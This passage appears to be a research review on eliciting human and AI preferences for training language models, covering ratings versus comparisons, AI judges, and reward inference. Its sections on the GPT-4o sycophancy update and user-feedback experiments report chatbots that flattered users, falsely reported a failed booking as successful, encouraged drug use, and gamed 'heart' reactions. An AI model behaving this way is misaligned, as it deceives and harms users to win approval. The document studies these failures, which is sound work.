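Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked fifteen experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. Each expert rated the paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as brush technique and composition, and also compared pairs of them. The experts agreed more when they compared paintings, with agreement averaging 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings on a scale where 1 means that everyone ranks the paintings in the same order. The difference remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgments.

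The study of painting experts is good evidence that ratings vary more from person to person than comparisons do, but it doesn't show that an expert's own ratings and comparisons conflict. Each expert had to place 50 paintings on a five-point scale, which makes many ties unavoidable, and some experts are stricter than others. Both problems would lower agreement between experts even if each had a single stable opinion of every painting.

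Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text, on its own judgments of paintings. They measured the rank correlation between its scores and the experts' ranking, which was 0.504 for the original model. Training on its own ratings raised the correlation to 0.557, and training on majority votes from its own comparisons raised it to 0.628. A more elaborate method, which turned comparisons into scores on a five-point scale, raised it to 0.709.

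The test here favors comparisons, which may be why they look like the better training data. Zhao and colleagues took the order of the paintings in the experts' ranking mainly from comparisons, and used ratings to fix the scale. They don't report how well the models matched a ranking based only on ratings. *GenArena* (2026) has a similar limitation. It ranks image-editing models by having an AI judge compare their outputs. This ranking has a correlation of 0.86 with a public leaderboard, compared with 0.36 for a ranking based on individual scores, but the leaderboard is also based on comparisons, in which people vote between pairs of outputs. Given Bansal and colleagues' results, a method of training or judging should have to do well on tests based on ratings and tests based on comparisons before anyone calls it better.

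### Feedback generated from one known reward

Two models trained on different kinds of feedback can behave differently even if what people wanted never conflicted. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) show this with simulated feedback in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They used ten computer environments, including walking robots and highway driving, in which the true reward is known. They generated six kinds of feedback from each environment's true reward.

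| Feedback | What the simulated person provides |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a short stretch of behaviour |
| Comparison | The better of two stretches |
| Demonstration | An example of expert behaviour |
| Correction | An improved version of a given stretch |
| Description | A score for a group of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive comparison | The better of two such groups |

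Metz and colleagues trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and then trained an agent on each reward model. Although all the feedback was error-free and came from the same true reward, the agents performed differently. The two kinds of descriptive feedback generally worked best, but demonstrations worked best for a simulated swimmer. Most of the reward models correlated closely with the true reward, but those trained on demonstrations and corrections did not. Even so, a simulated humanoid trained on rewards that had little correlation with the true reward performed almost as well as the expert.

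When models trained on real people's ratings differ from models trained on their comparisons, some of the difference may come from how much information each kind of feedback carries. A comparison can distinguish two stretches of behavior that would get the same score on a ten-point scale. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can also rule out more possible rewards than demonstrations or corrections can. A demonstration only shows that one course of action is at least as good as others from the same starting point, whereas people can compare courses of action that start in different places. The proof assumes that there is one true reward and that the feedback reflects it.

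Metz and colleagues also tried averaging the six reward models. The combination matched the best single kind of feedback for a running robot but did no better than average for a two-legged walker. Since all six came from one reward, conflicting human preferences can't explain the failure. The experiment also can't show what would happen if people's ratings and comparisons conflicted. Researchers could separate the two causes by simulating ratings and comparisons from one reward, with realistic errors, and checking whether the trained models differ as much as those trained on people's actual answers.

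### The GPT-4o update

In the best-known case from a deployed product, OpenAI added users' clicks to the rewards for GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

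OpenAI said that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. Someone who reads a reply that takes her side in a quarrel may well click thumbs-up, while an annotator with written guidelines might mark the same reply down.

The episode is weak evidence about clicks because the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, among other changes. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own and that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. It has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the click reward, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

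Before release, OpenAI tested the update with a small number of users, and their clicks and side-by-side preferences suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, partly because of the users' positive responses. Thumbs-up clicks are a poor check on a model trained to earn them, for the same reason that ratings favored the ratings-trained model in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI did not report the side-by-side preferences separately, so it is unclear whether users would have noticed the flattery more easily with another answer to compare.

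OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The timing of developers' questions is also part of the elicitation method. A user may like being told to quit her job when she reads the reply but regret taking the advice a month later.

### Experiments with user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when clicks are the only reward. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned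 the error. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

The feedback in this scenario accurately recorded how satisfied the user was at that moment. The same user would presumably have answered differently at the airport. In another scenario, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits, such as drug use, in users who responded well to encouragement. It did this even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, and it behaved appropriately with most of the others.

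Because clicks were the only reward, Williams and colleagues could attribute these changes to the feedback, which is impossible for GPT-4o. But they designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that some scenarios are unrealistic. The experiments show that a chatbot can learn to exploit such feedback, but not how often real users give it.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Meta that varied only the weight given to user clicks when training a chatbot. The clicks were "Love" reactions, hearts that users can add to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama3-70B. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, which came from annotators' comparisons, but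 each gave a different weight to hearts. Real users were then randomly assigned to one of the three versions.

| Result | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in the helpfulness reward | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The chatbots trained on hearts became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The length of their replies hardly changed. They also said goodbye more often, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

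Users give hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, so a 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The same version said "bye" in roughly 21,000 more replies per million. Feedback from a few users therefore changed the replies that many other users saw. The evidence for the 28% increase is strong, but the 9.7% increase is less certain because the statistical test treats every prompt as independent, even though one person may send many.

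This is the clearest evidence that adding a kind of feedback changes how a deployed chatbot behaves, but it doesn't test procedure invariance. Users gave the hearts, while trained annotators made the helpfulness comparisons. The two groups also answered different questions, so even one person could give a heart to one reply for its warmth and prefer another for its usefulness without contradicting herself.

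Han and colleagues also counted every reply without a heart as a negative example, even though most satisfied users never click anything. Hearts therefore differ from ratings, which record a judgment of every reply a person sees. *WildReward* (2026) instead uses users' reactions during conversations. It sorts them into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and leaves out ambiguous ones. This avoids treating silence as disapproval, but the reward model learns only from people who made their opinion clear.

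Testing procedure invariance on a real product would require showing the same replies to users from the same population and asking one question about those replies in two forms. For example, a company could show users two replies together, then ask some users to rate how helpful each reply was and others to choose the more helpful one. It could then train one model on each set of answers and test both models by both methods, as Bansal and colleagues did, but with human feedback and a chatbot that learns from it.

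## AI models as judges and as subjects

An AI model can replace a human annotator in supplying the judgments that train another model, as GPT-3.5 did for Bansal and colleagues. Researchers also question models about their own values, much as psychologists question people. If the form of the question changes an AI judge's verdicts, the model trained on them may learn something the developer didn't intend. Researchers may also mistake an effect of their questions for an effect of training if the form of the question changes a model's answers about its own values.

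### Distractors in scores and comparisons

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges are easier to mislead when they compare answers than when they score them one at a time. A language model rewrote answers to add a "distractor", a feature that should not affect the verdict. Some rewrites sounded more assertive, some used longer and more complex language, and some were sycophantic, with a very polite and accommodating tone. The rewriting model was told not to change facts or correct errors. The judges were four open-weight models, two small and two with about 70 billion parameters. They either scored single answers from 1 to 7 or compared two answers, with the option of calling a tie.

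In the main test, the judges first evaluated pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench, a public set of open-ended questions. Tripathi and colleagues then added a distractor to the losing answer and had the judges evaluate the pair again. That answer then won in about 35% of cases when the judges compared answers, but in only about 9% when they scored them.

A scale that gives most answers the same mark would also look robust, because it misses real differences. Another experiment addressed this by telling the judges to consider only formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. When both answers followed every rule, the judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. The researchers also wrote answers that broke one, two or all three rules. Without distractors, the two larger judges could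 identify the better answer by either method, especially when the worse one broke several rules. Making the worse answer assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons when it broke only one or two rules, but hardly affected the accuracy of scores. So the scores did reflect real differences, at least in formatting.

The 35% figure is harder to interpret. The average flip rates for the three distractors were almost identical, at 35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%, even though an assertive tone has little in common with a deferential one. Much of the effect may come from something all the rewrites shared, such as the prose style of o3-mini, which is newer than the models that wrote the original answers. A neutral rewrite would have shown how many verdicts flip when only the wording changes.

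The human experiments suggest why comparison might mislead a judge. Comparing options drew people's attention to their differences, both relevant ones, like the number of entries in Hsee's dictionaries, and ones that hardly mattered, like the gap between 80 and 240 copies sold in Hsee and Zhang's study. Comparing two chatbot answers can reveal that one omits a step, but if the answers differ only in tone, the judge may choose between them based on tone.

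Li and Hsee's work on justifiability implies that flattery should matter less in a comparison, but the result for sycophancy was the opposite. However, nobody has shown that people would respond differently to these particular answers, and politeness may be a legitimate advantage on an open-ended question.

A model trained on such comparisons could learn to sound confident instead of becoming more accurate. Tripathi and colleagues found a similar problem with rankings of chatbots. When they made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons, while a ranking based on scores changed less.

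### Later tests of AI judges

Tripathi and colleagues tested only open-weight judges from 2024. Later studies include stronger models but mostly measure whether scores and comparisons agree, not whether distractors mislead the judge. Feng and colleagues found widespread disagreement even when they averaged two scores for each answer. GPT-5-Chat was more consistent than most judges but still performed poorly on their harder questions.

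Feng and colleagues blame the scores, because a judge that sees only one answer must rely on a poorly calibrated internal scale. Tripathi and colleagues recommend scores for tasks such as following instructions. Both could be right, since a judge comparing two answers may detect small differences better but also be more easily affected by irrelevant ones.

Some of the disagreement comes from coarse scales. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes judges that score one answer below another but prefer it when comparing the two. Part of its remedy is to average the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5. The most likely mark is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 4.1. The paper's methods significantly reduced the inconsistencies.

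Judges also have trouble with pairs of answers that are close in quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes a decisive verdict from a meaningful difference in quality, since a judge may pick a clear winner between two answers that it scores almost equally. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons responsible for most inconsistency often matter least for recovering a human ranking. This is reassuring for ranking chatbots but less so for training, where developers often compare several answers from the same model, and a small but consistent bias towards assertive answers could add up over thousands of close pairs.

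Developers can also train the judge to be consistent. *FairJudge* (2026) reports much better agreement between scores and comparisons after such training. But a consistent judge can still be wrong, because it could have become consistent by favoring assertive answers both when scoring and when comparing.

### Evidence for coherent preferences

When a model is the subject, researchers want to know whether its answers reflect values at all. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that they do. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers put each question in both orders, usually asked it ten times, and fitted a utility to the answers with the formula

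P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² is the variance around it. As in the Bradley-Terry model, a larger gap in utility makes the choice more predictable, but here some outcomes can be noisier than others.

The largest models gave circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with about a quarter if they had answered at random. The fitted utilities also predicted new choices better in larger models. GPT-4o's utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them or relabelled the options. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

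Mazeika and colleagues also offered an explanation for cases where the order of the options mattered. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" regardless of which option was listed first. But in either order, it chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They concluded that GPT-4o expressed indifference by always answering "A" when it had to pick one.

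Newer models also choose consistently. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of choices left out of the fit. It also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, so a model that chooses consistently may not act on the same preferences.

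Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, looked more closely at one kind of preference. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, answering with a single letter and no reasoning. Each portfolio had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent. Buchanan and Foster described the models' choices with the utility

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

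where a larger β means greater aversion to risk. Their estimates ranged from about 0.003 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Mistral's Ministral 3. Suppose one portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 15%, and another returns 14% with a standard deviation of 35%. With a β of 0.003, their utilities are 7.1 and 9.7, so the riskier one is better. With a β of 0.011, they are 4.8 and −1.6, so the safer one is better.

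The models rarely made circular choices, and they always recognized when one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk. But they were sensitive to features that should not matter. When both options were the same portfolio, most models strongly favored one label. Buchanan and Foster point out that this costs the investor nothing, since the portfolio is the same either way.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both originals was more troubling, because it changed how strongly the models preferred one original to the other. GPT-4o's average score on this test corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of more than five, which could lower the chance of picking the first portfolio from 60% to 21%. Buchanan and Foster conclude that models rank options fairly consistently but that the strength of their preferences is less stable, which affects the final choice mainly when two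 options are close.

This evidence for coherence comes mostly from choices, so it doesn't establish procedure invariance. Like Loomes and Pogrebna's participants, a model could have one coherent ranking when it chooses and another when it names prices.

### Forced choices and neutral answers

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would apparently trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked the same model to compare lives from eleven countries on two scales. It favored some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but when a five-point scale offered "No preference" in the middle, it chose that answer for every pair.

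As with Bigman and Gray's questions about self-driving cars, the two results are compatible if the preference is very slight. But a model that really had a ten-to-one preference should clearly favor the Japanese life when one life is at stake on each side.

Khan and colleagues did not settle which answer is more accurate, because they averaged ratings of countries and did not estimate exchange rates. A better test would ask a model to choose between saving ten American lives and saving one Japanese life, with the neutral answer also available. A model that values lives equally should save the ten. If the model chose the neutral answer instead, it might just have learned to avoid ranking nationalities. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly.

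Khan and colleagues also changed the response scale. They used 600 pairs of cover letters, each pair rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Five models either stated how strongly they preferred one letter to the other or rated each letter separately. The average preference differed significantly between the two methods on three of the six cultural dimensions. In a separate survey of 180 questions, Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of the full text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data.

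### Stated principles and specific decisions

A model may endorse a principle but not follow it in a particular case. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) paired each of 23 general questions with several specific scenarios. For example, they asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then asked the model to choose "she" or "he" for a nurse. They estimated how often each model endorsed a principle across ten paraphrases and how often its decisions followed that principle. The two rates differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

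Many of these differences are not contradictions. One general question is whether people care more about looks than financial success when choosing a partner, while in the scenario the model plays a man called Peter and picks between two women. A person could easily believe one thing about people in general and choose differently for Peter. The study shows that general statements are a poor guide to a model's decisions, but it doesn't isolate procedure invariance, because the questions often differ in meaning.

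In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models the same questions but changed which answers they could give. The models compared pairs of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that put those values in conflict. The researchers ranked the values once from the comparisons and once from the dilemmas, then measured the correlation between the two rankings. Neutral answers ("Equal Preference" and "Depends") did not count towards either ranking.

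| Neutral answers in abstract comparisons | Neutral answers in dilemmas | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Yes | No | Generally higher, about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Yes | Yes | Near zero or negative for many models |

A neutral option in the abstract comparisons probably removed weak preferences and left a ranking based on stronger ones. When the dilemmas also had neutral options, many models chose them so often that few decisions remained to rank, so the near-zero correlations don't show that the models act against their stated values. Researchers could find substantial agreement or almost none between the same model's stated values and its decisions, depending on which answers they allow.

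### Votes, prices and choices

Economists have long known that people may vote for a tax higher than the most they say they would pay. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) found a larger version of this problem in some models. It presented nine scenarios as referendums on a tax and also asked older models for the highest yearly tax they would accept. Claude Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, but it voted yes to a tax of $3,000 every time. GPT-4o mini's answers ranged from $400 to $1,200, and it voted yes to $3,000 in 87% of cases.

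The difference is especially hard to defend because the referendums assumed a lower income. However, a model that votes yes to almost any tax may tend to answer yes regardless of the question, in which case its votes are weak evidence of what it values. The prices were also unreliable. When the models could reason before naming a price, Haiku's answers were 2.8 times as high and GPT-4o's were 2.3 times as high.

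Models' predictions of someone else's preferences can also be inconsistent with each other. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) studies systems that turn a person's description of what she wants into numbers. Suppose a model predicts that she would pay at most $50 for item A and $30 for item B. If the shop sells A for $35 and B for $10, she gains $15 of value from A and $20 from B, so the model should predict that she would take B. The paper finds that the prices and choices that models predict do not fit a single utility in this way.

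Researchers can infer prices from choices between options that cost different amounts, instead of asking for them directly. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that paraphrasing the questions still produced a wide spread in the inferred prices. Larger models mostly gave economically coherent answers, but in some scenarios they too failed to.

### Whether models copy human biases

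Language models learn from text that includes many descriptions of human bias, so a model might overvalue a long shot because it has learned that people do. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily models copy behaviour described in a prompt. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two fictional currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. When the prompt said that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, the models also tended to favour Tenits. The models favoured Tenits about as much when the prompt said only that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, a choice that anyone indifferent between the currencies would make.

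The models also copied loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A report about 43 people influenced them about as much as a report about 10,583 people. In another experiment, GPT-4o read the abstract of one of several scientific papers before deciding whether to accept gambles. Its decisions implied that it weighted losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion, 1.04 times after one that reported almost none, and 1.09 times with no abstract.

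This is weaker evidence of blind copying than it seems, because the prompt told the model to use only the information in the abstract. GPT-4o could reasonably have taken that as a request to answer like the people in the study. Yechiam and Tarabeih also supplied all the information in the prompt, so their experiments can't measure how much bias models absorb during training.

Researchers could test whether reversals come from imitation by using options that look nothing like the famous pairs of bets. If a model reversed its preferences only on familiar bets, imitation would be the likely cause. The cause matters less when the model is a judge, because a copied bias affects training data just as any other bias does. It matters more when researchers use models to study preferences, because a model that repeats a published human result may not provide independent evidence for it.

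### Comparing two trained models

These results make it harder to show that the way people are asked changes the values a model learns. Suppose a developer trains one chatbot on people's comparisons and another on their ratings, then asks each to choose between short and long answers. The first picks the short answer 70% of the time and the second 50%. Training may have changed how much the chatbots favor brevity, or only how they respond to forced choices. If the first chatbot also gives short answers relatively higher scores and writes shorter replies, it is much more likely that training changed how much they favor brevity.

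A bias in the test matters less if it affects both chatbots equally. If both vote yes too often by the same amount, for example, the difference between their votes may still be informative. But training can change how a model responds to a particular format. In Mahajan and colleagues' abstract comparisons, some models gave neutral answers about half the time and others every time. Two chatbots with the same values could therefore produce different rankings because one answers "Depends" more often. Training each chatbot several times with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

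Buchanan and Foster provide some evidence that tests can detect a preference that training produced. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of either 0.0001 or 0.0045, then estimated β from choices between portfolios that the models had not seen in training. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. But the training and the test used the same kind of question, so the result doesn't show whether the two copies would also name different prices for a portfolio or give users different financial advice.

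*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a broader design, comparing the results of fifteen choice tests with preferences inferred from strategic games. Researchers could give similar tests to chatbots trained on different kinds of feedback, and add ratings, prices and ordinary user requests. The user requests are especially important because two chatbots might answer questions about their values differently but give users much the same replies.

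## Whether one reward can be recovered from several kinds of answer

If annotators choose the short answer about basil but rate the long one higher, they may still have one set of values, which the choices, the ratings or both reflect inaccurately. A developer who knew how each method distorted the annotators' responses could correct for it and fit a single reward to both the choices and the ratings.

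### Each method as a separate channel

Roboticists have developed this idea furthest, because robots can learn from many kinds of human behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice that a person makes, more or less well, according to one reward. Suppose a household robot is about to cross a rug and its owner switches it off. The designer first lists the owner's options, which were to press the switch or leave it alone. The designer then works out what the robot would do after each, a step that Jeon and colleagues call grounding. If she presses the switch, the robot stands still, and if she doesn't, it crosses the rug. The chance that she picks option c is

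P(c) = e^(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(β r(ψ(c′))),

where ψ(c) is the behaviour that follows from c, and the sum covers all of her options. If β is zero she picks at random, and if it is very large she almost always picks the option with the highest reward. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward gap multiplied by β.

The robot can now learn from what she did. Suppose it initially considers two rewards equally likely. Under one, crossing the rug is 2 points worse than standing still, and under the other it is 1 point better. With a β of 1, she would press the switch 88% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. After she presses it, the probability that she wants the rug left alone rises from 50% to 77%.

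Other kinds of feedback add factors to the same calculation, each with its own β. She might also hastily compare two routes and pick the one around the rug. If β is 0.5 for hasty comparisons and the routes' rewards differ by the same amounts as before, the probability rises to 86%. Multiplying the factors is valid only if her answers are independent once the reward is known. NVIDIA's annotators may have broken this condition if they matched their preferences to the ratings they had just given. Treating the rating and the preference as separate evidence would then count one judgment twice.

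Grounding can also change what an answer means. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward or punish a robot based on how its performance compares with what they expected. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply might therefore mean that the user expected better, even if the reply was good.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and emergency stops. It models ratings with cutpoints, which are the levels of perceived quality at which a person moves from one mark to the next. If an answer has a reward of 1 and the cutpoint between a 3 and a 4 is 1.5, the answer gets at least a 4 about 38% of the time. A harsher rater with a cutpoint of 2.5 gives it at least a 4 about 18% of the time. The cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced, so a one-point difference at the top of the scale can reflect a larger difference in perceived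 quality than one in the middle.

Fitting one reward to all the feedback together worked much better than averaging separately trained reward models, a method that had given Metz and colleagues mixed results. In a lunar landing game, averaging scored 59.9 and the joint fit 93.5, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is play trained on the true reward. The joint fit also held up under some wrong assumptions. In one grid world, when the simulated people were noisier than assumed, an agent that learned only from comparisons fell from 80 to 20, while one that learned from all four kinds of feedback fell only from 100 to 90. Bad demonstrations did more damage, cutting the joint fit's score to 50.

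These tests provide little evidence about preference reversals, because the feedback was simulated and none of the errors made ratings favour different behaviour from comparisons. Baur and colleagues leave systematic human biases to future work. In their model, a higher reward always makes an option more likely both to win a comparison and to get a high rating. Changing β or the cutpoints changes how reliable the answers are and how people use the scale, but it can't make the same people choose A over B but rate B higher on average. To fit that pattern with one reward, the developer needs a term for what each method adds or takes away.

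### Learning from a known bias

Besides correcting for bias, such a term can also let a researcher learn things from biased answers that unbiased ones don't reveal. In the contingent weighting model, a person prefers a 3/36 chance of $100 to a 28/36 chance of $10 only if she gives the prize a weight above about 0.97. Suppose a researcher knows that a student's true weight is either 0.5 or 0.8, and that she chooses according to it. She takes the safer bet in both cases, so the researcher can't tell from her choice which weight is hers. But if pricing always adds 0.4 to the weight, her weight when pricing is either 0.9 or 1.2. She prices the long shot higher only in the second case, so the researcher can tell from her prices which true weight she has.

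*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports the same effect in simulations. In one, a driver had to merge into traffic, and an algorithm tried to infer from her driving which of four rewards she had. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way under all four, so the algorithm learned almost nothing. When she planned only three steps ahead, she would go off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to her, and the algorithm gained about half the information it needed to identify her reward.

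All this depends on modelling the bias correctly. If the researcher took the student's prices at face value, she would conclude that the weight was above 0.97, when its true value is 0.8. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematic bias as random noise could be worse than learning nothing from the person's behaviour. But an algorithm that assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength often still did much better than one that assumed noise.

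Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because nobody can look up a real person's reward to check the result. Economists call the underlying problem identification. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes it as whether data can distinguish the true model from others that fit the observations equally well. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the reward into a simulation, but developers who collect human judgments can't.

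### Values and biases that produce the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to recover a person's reward. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all of her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, meaning what she does in each situation. They show that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy.

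The proof takes one line, because one such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. An annotator who always picks the short answer may value short answers, or she may value long ones and have a planner that always picks the short one.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more data can't help. Their result also depends on putting no restrictions on the planner. An observer who assumes that people choose the better option more than half of the time can rule out most rewards. Under the theorem, some explanations can still be more believable than others, but the reason for rejecting one has to come from something other than the behaviour.

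A wrong guess could leave the person much worse off than she needed to be. Suppose we measure how bad a result is by how far it falls short of the best the AI system could have done for her. Without assumptions about the planner, whatever the system does on her behalf, there is some reward she might have for which the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not reliably recover her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and show that absurd explanations are among the simplest. For example, she might want nothing and just follow her policy, or she might be perfectly rational with the sole goal of doing exactly what she does. Any sensible explanation also has an almost equally simple counterpart that reverses both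 the reward and the planner, so that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always acts against it.

These results assume a programming language that can express operations such as reversing a reward in a few words, which seems reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. The point about twins doesn't depend on that argument and is enough to show that simplicity can't distinguish a preference from its opposite.

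Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. The two rewards are opposites, but they lead to the same call. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help, but only if we also assume that she wants the same thing in both games. People judge what others want and believe all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake.

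### Three explanations of one person's answers

The problem remains even if the planner has to be realistic. Suppose a student's answers to many questions show that she gives the prize a weight of 0.8 when choosing between bets and 1.2 when pricing them. A researcher assumes that she has one true weight, to which each method adds a fixed bias. At least three explanations fit her answers perfectly. The last two columns show how much cash the bets from the earlier example are worth to her under each explanation.

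| True weight | Bias when choosing | Bias when pricing | Value of the safer bet | Value of the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | None | +0.4 | $7.30 | $4.48 |
| 1.0 | −0.2 | +0.2 | $7.78 | $8.33 |
| 1.2 | −0.4 | None | $8.11 | $12.61 |

The differences matter to anyone acting for her, because she should sell the long shot for $6 if her true weight is 0.8 but keep it if the weight is 1.0 or 1.2. But all three rows predict the same choices and prices, so collecting more of either would make the estimates of 0.8 and 1.2 more precise without showing which row is correct.

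Looking for the explanation with the least bias doesn't identify the true weight. The sizes of the two biases add up to 0.4 in every row, and would for any true weight between 0.8 and 1.2. If the researcher squares the biases before adding them, a true weight of 1.0 gives the smallest total, 0.08 compared with 0.16 for the other two, but only because of the squaring and not because of anything the student did.

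A third method adds another unknown bias. If she gives the prize a weight of 0.7 when rating bets, there are three measurements and four unknowns, which are her true weight and the bias of each method. Assuming that the biases cancel out would make her true weight solvable, but the result would be 1.0 from choices and prices alone and 0.9 once the ratings are included. Her values would then seem to depend on which methods the researcher used.

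Evidence about how people reach their answers can narrow the possibilities without settling which is right. Schkade and Johnson found that people look more at prizes when pricing than when choosing, which supports the idea that people give the prize more weight when pricing. But the finding doesn't show whether they give prizes too much attention when pricing or too little when choosing.

### Why a pooled reward depends on the sampling plan

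Developers can avoid the question by fitting one reward to all the data without any bias terms, but the result then depends on how many judgments they collect by each method. In Tversky and colleagues' experiment on the causes of preference reversal, people favoured the safer bet 74% of the time when choosing and 34% when pricing. If these averages described a single pair of bets, and a developer turned the prices into comparisons and mixed them with the choices, the proportion of each would determine which bet the reward favoured.

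| Share of the data that are choices | Share of judgments favouring the safer bet | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66% | 0.66 in favour of the safer bet |
| 40% | 50% | None |
| 20% | 42% | 0.32 in favour of the long shot |

A larger dataset with the same mix of answers would only estimate the same gap more precisely. Two companies could each collect a million judgments from the same population and train their models to favor opposite bets, just because one company could collect prices more cheaply.

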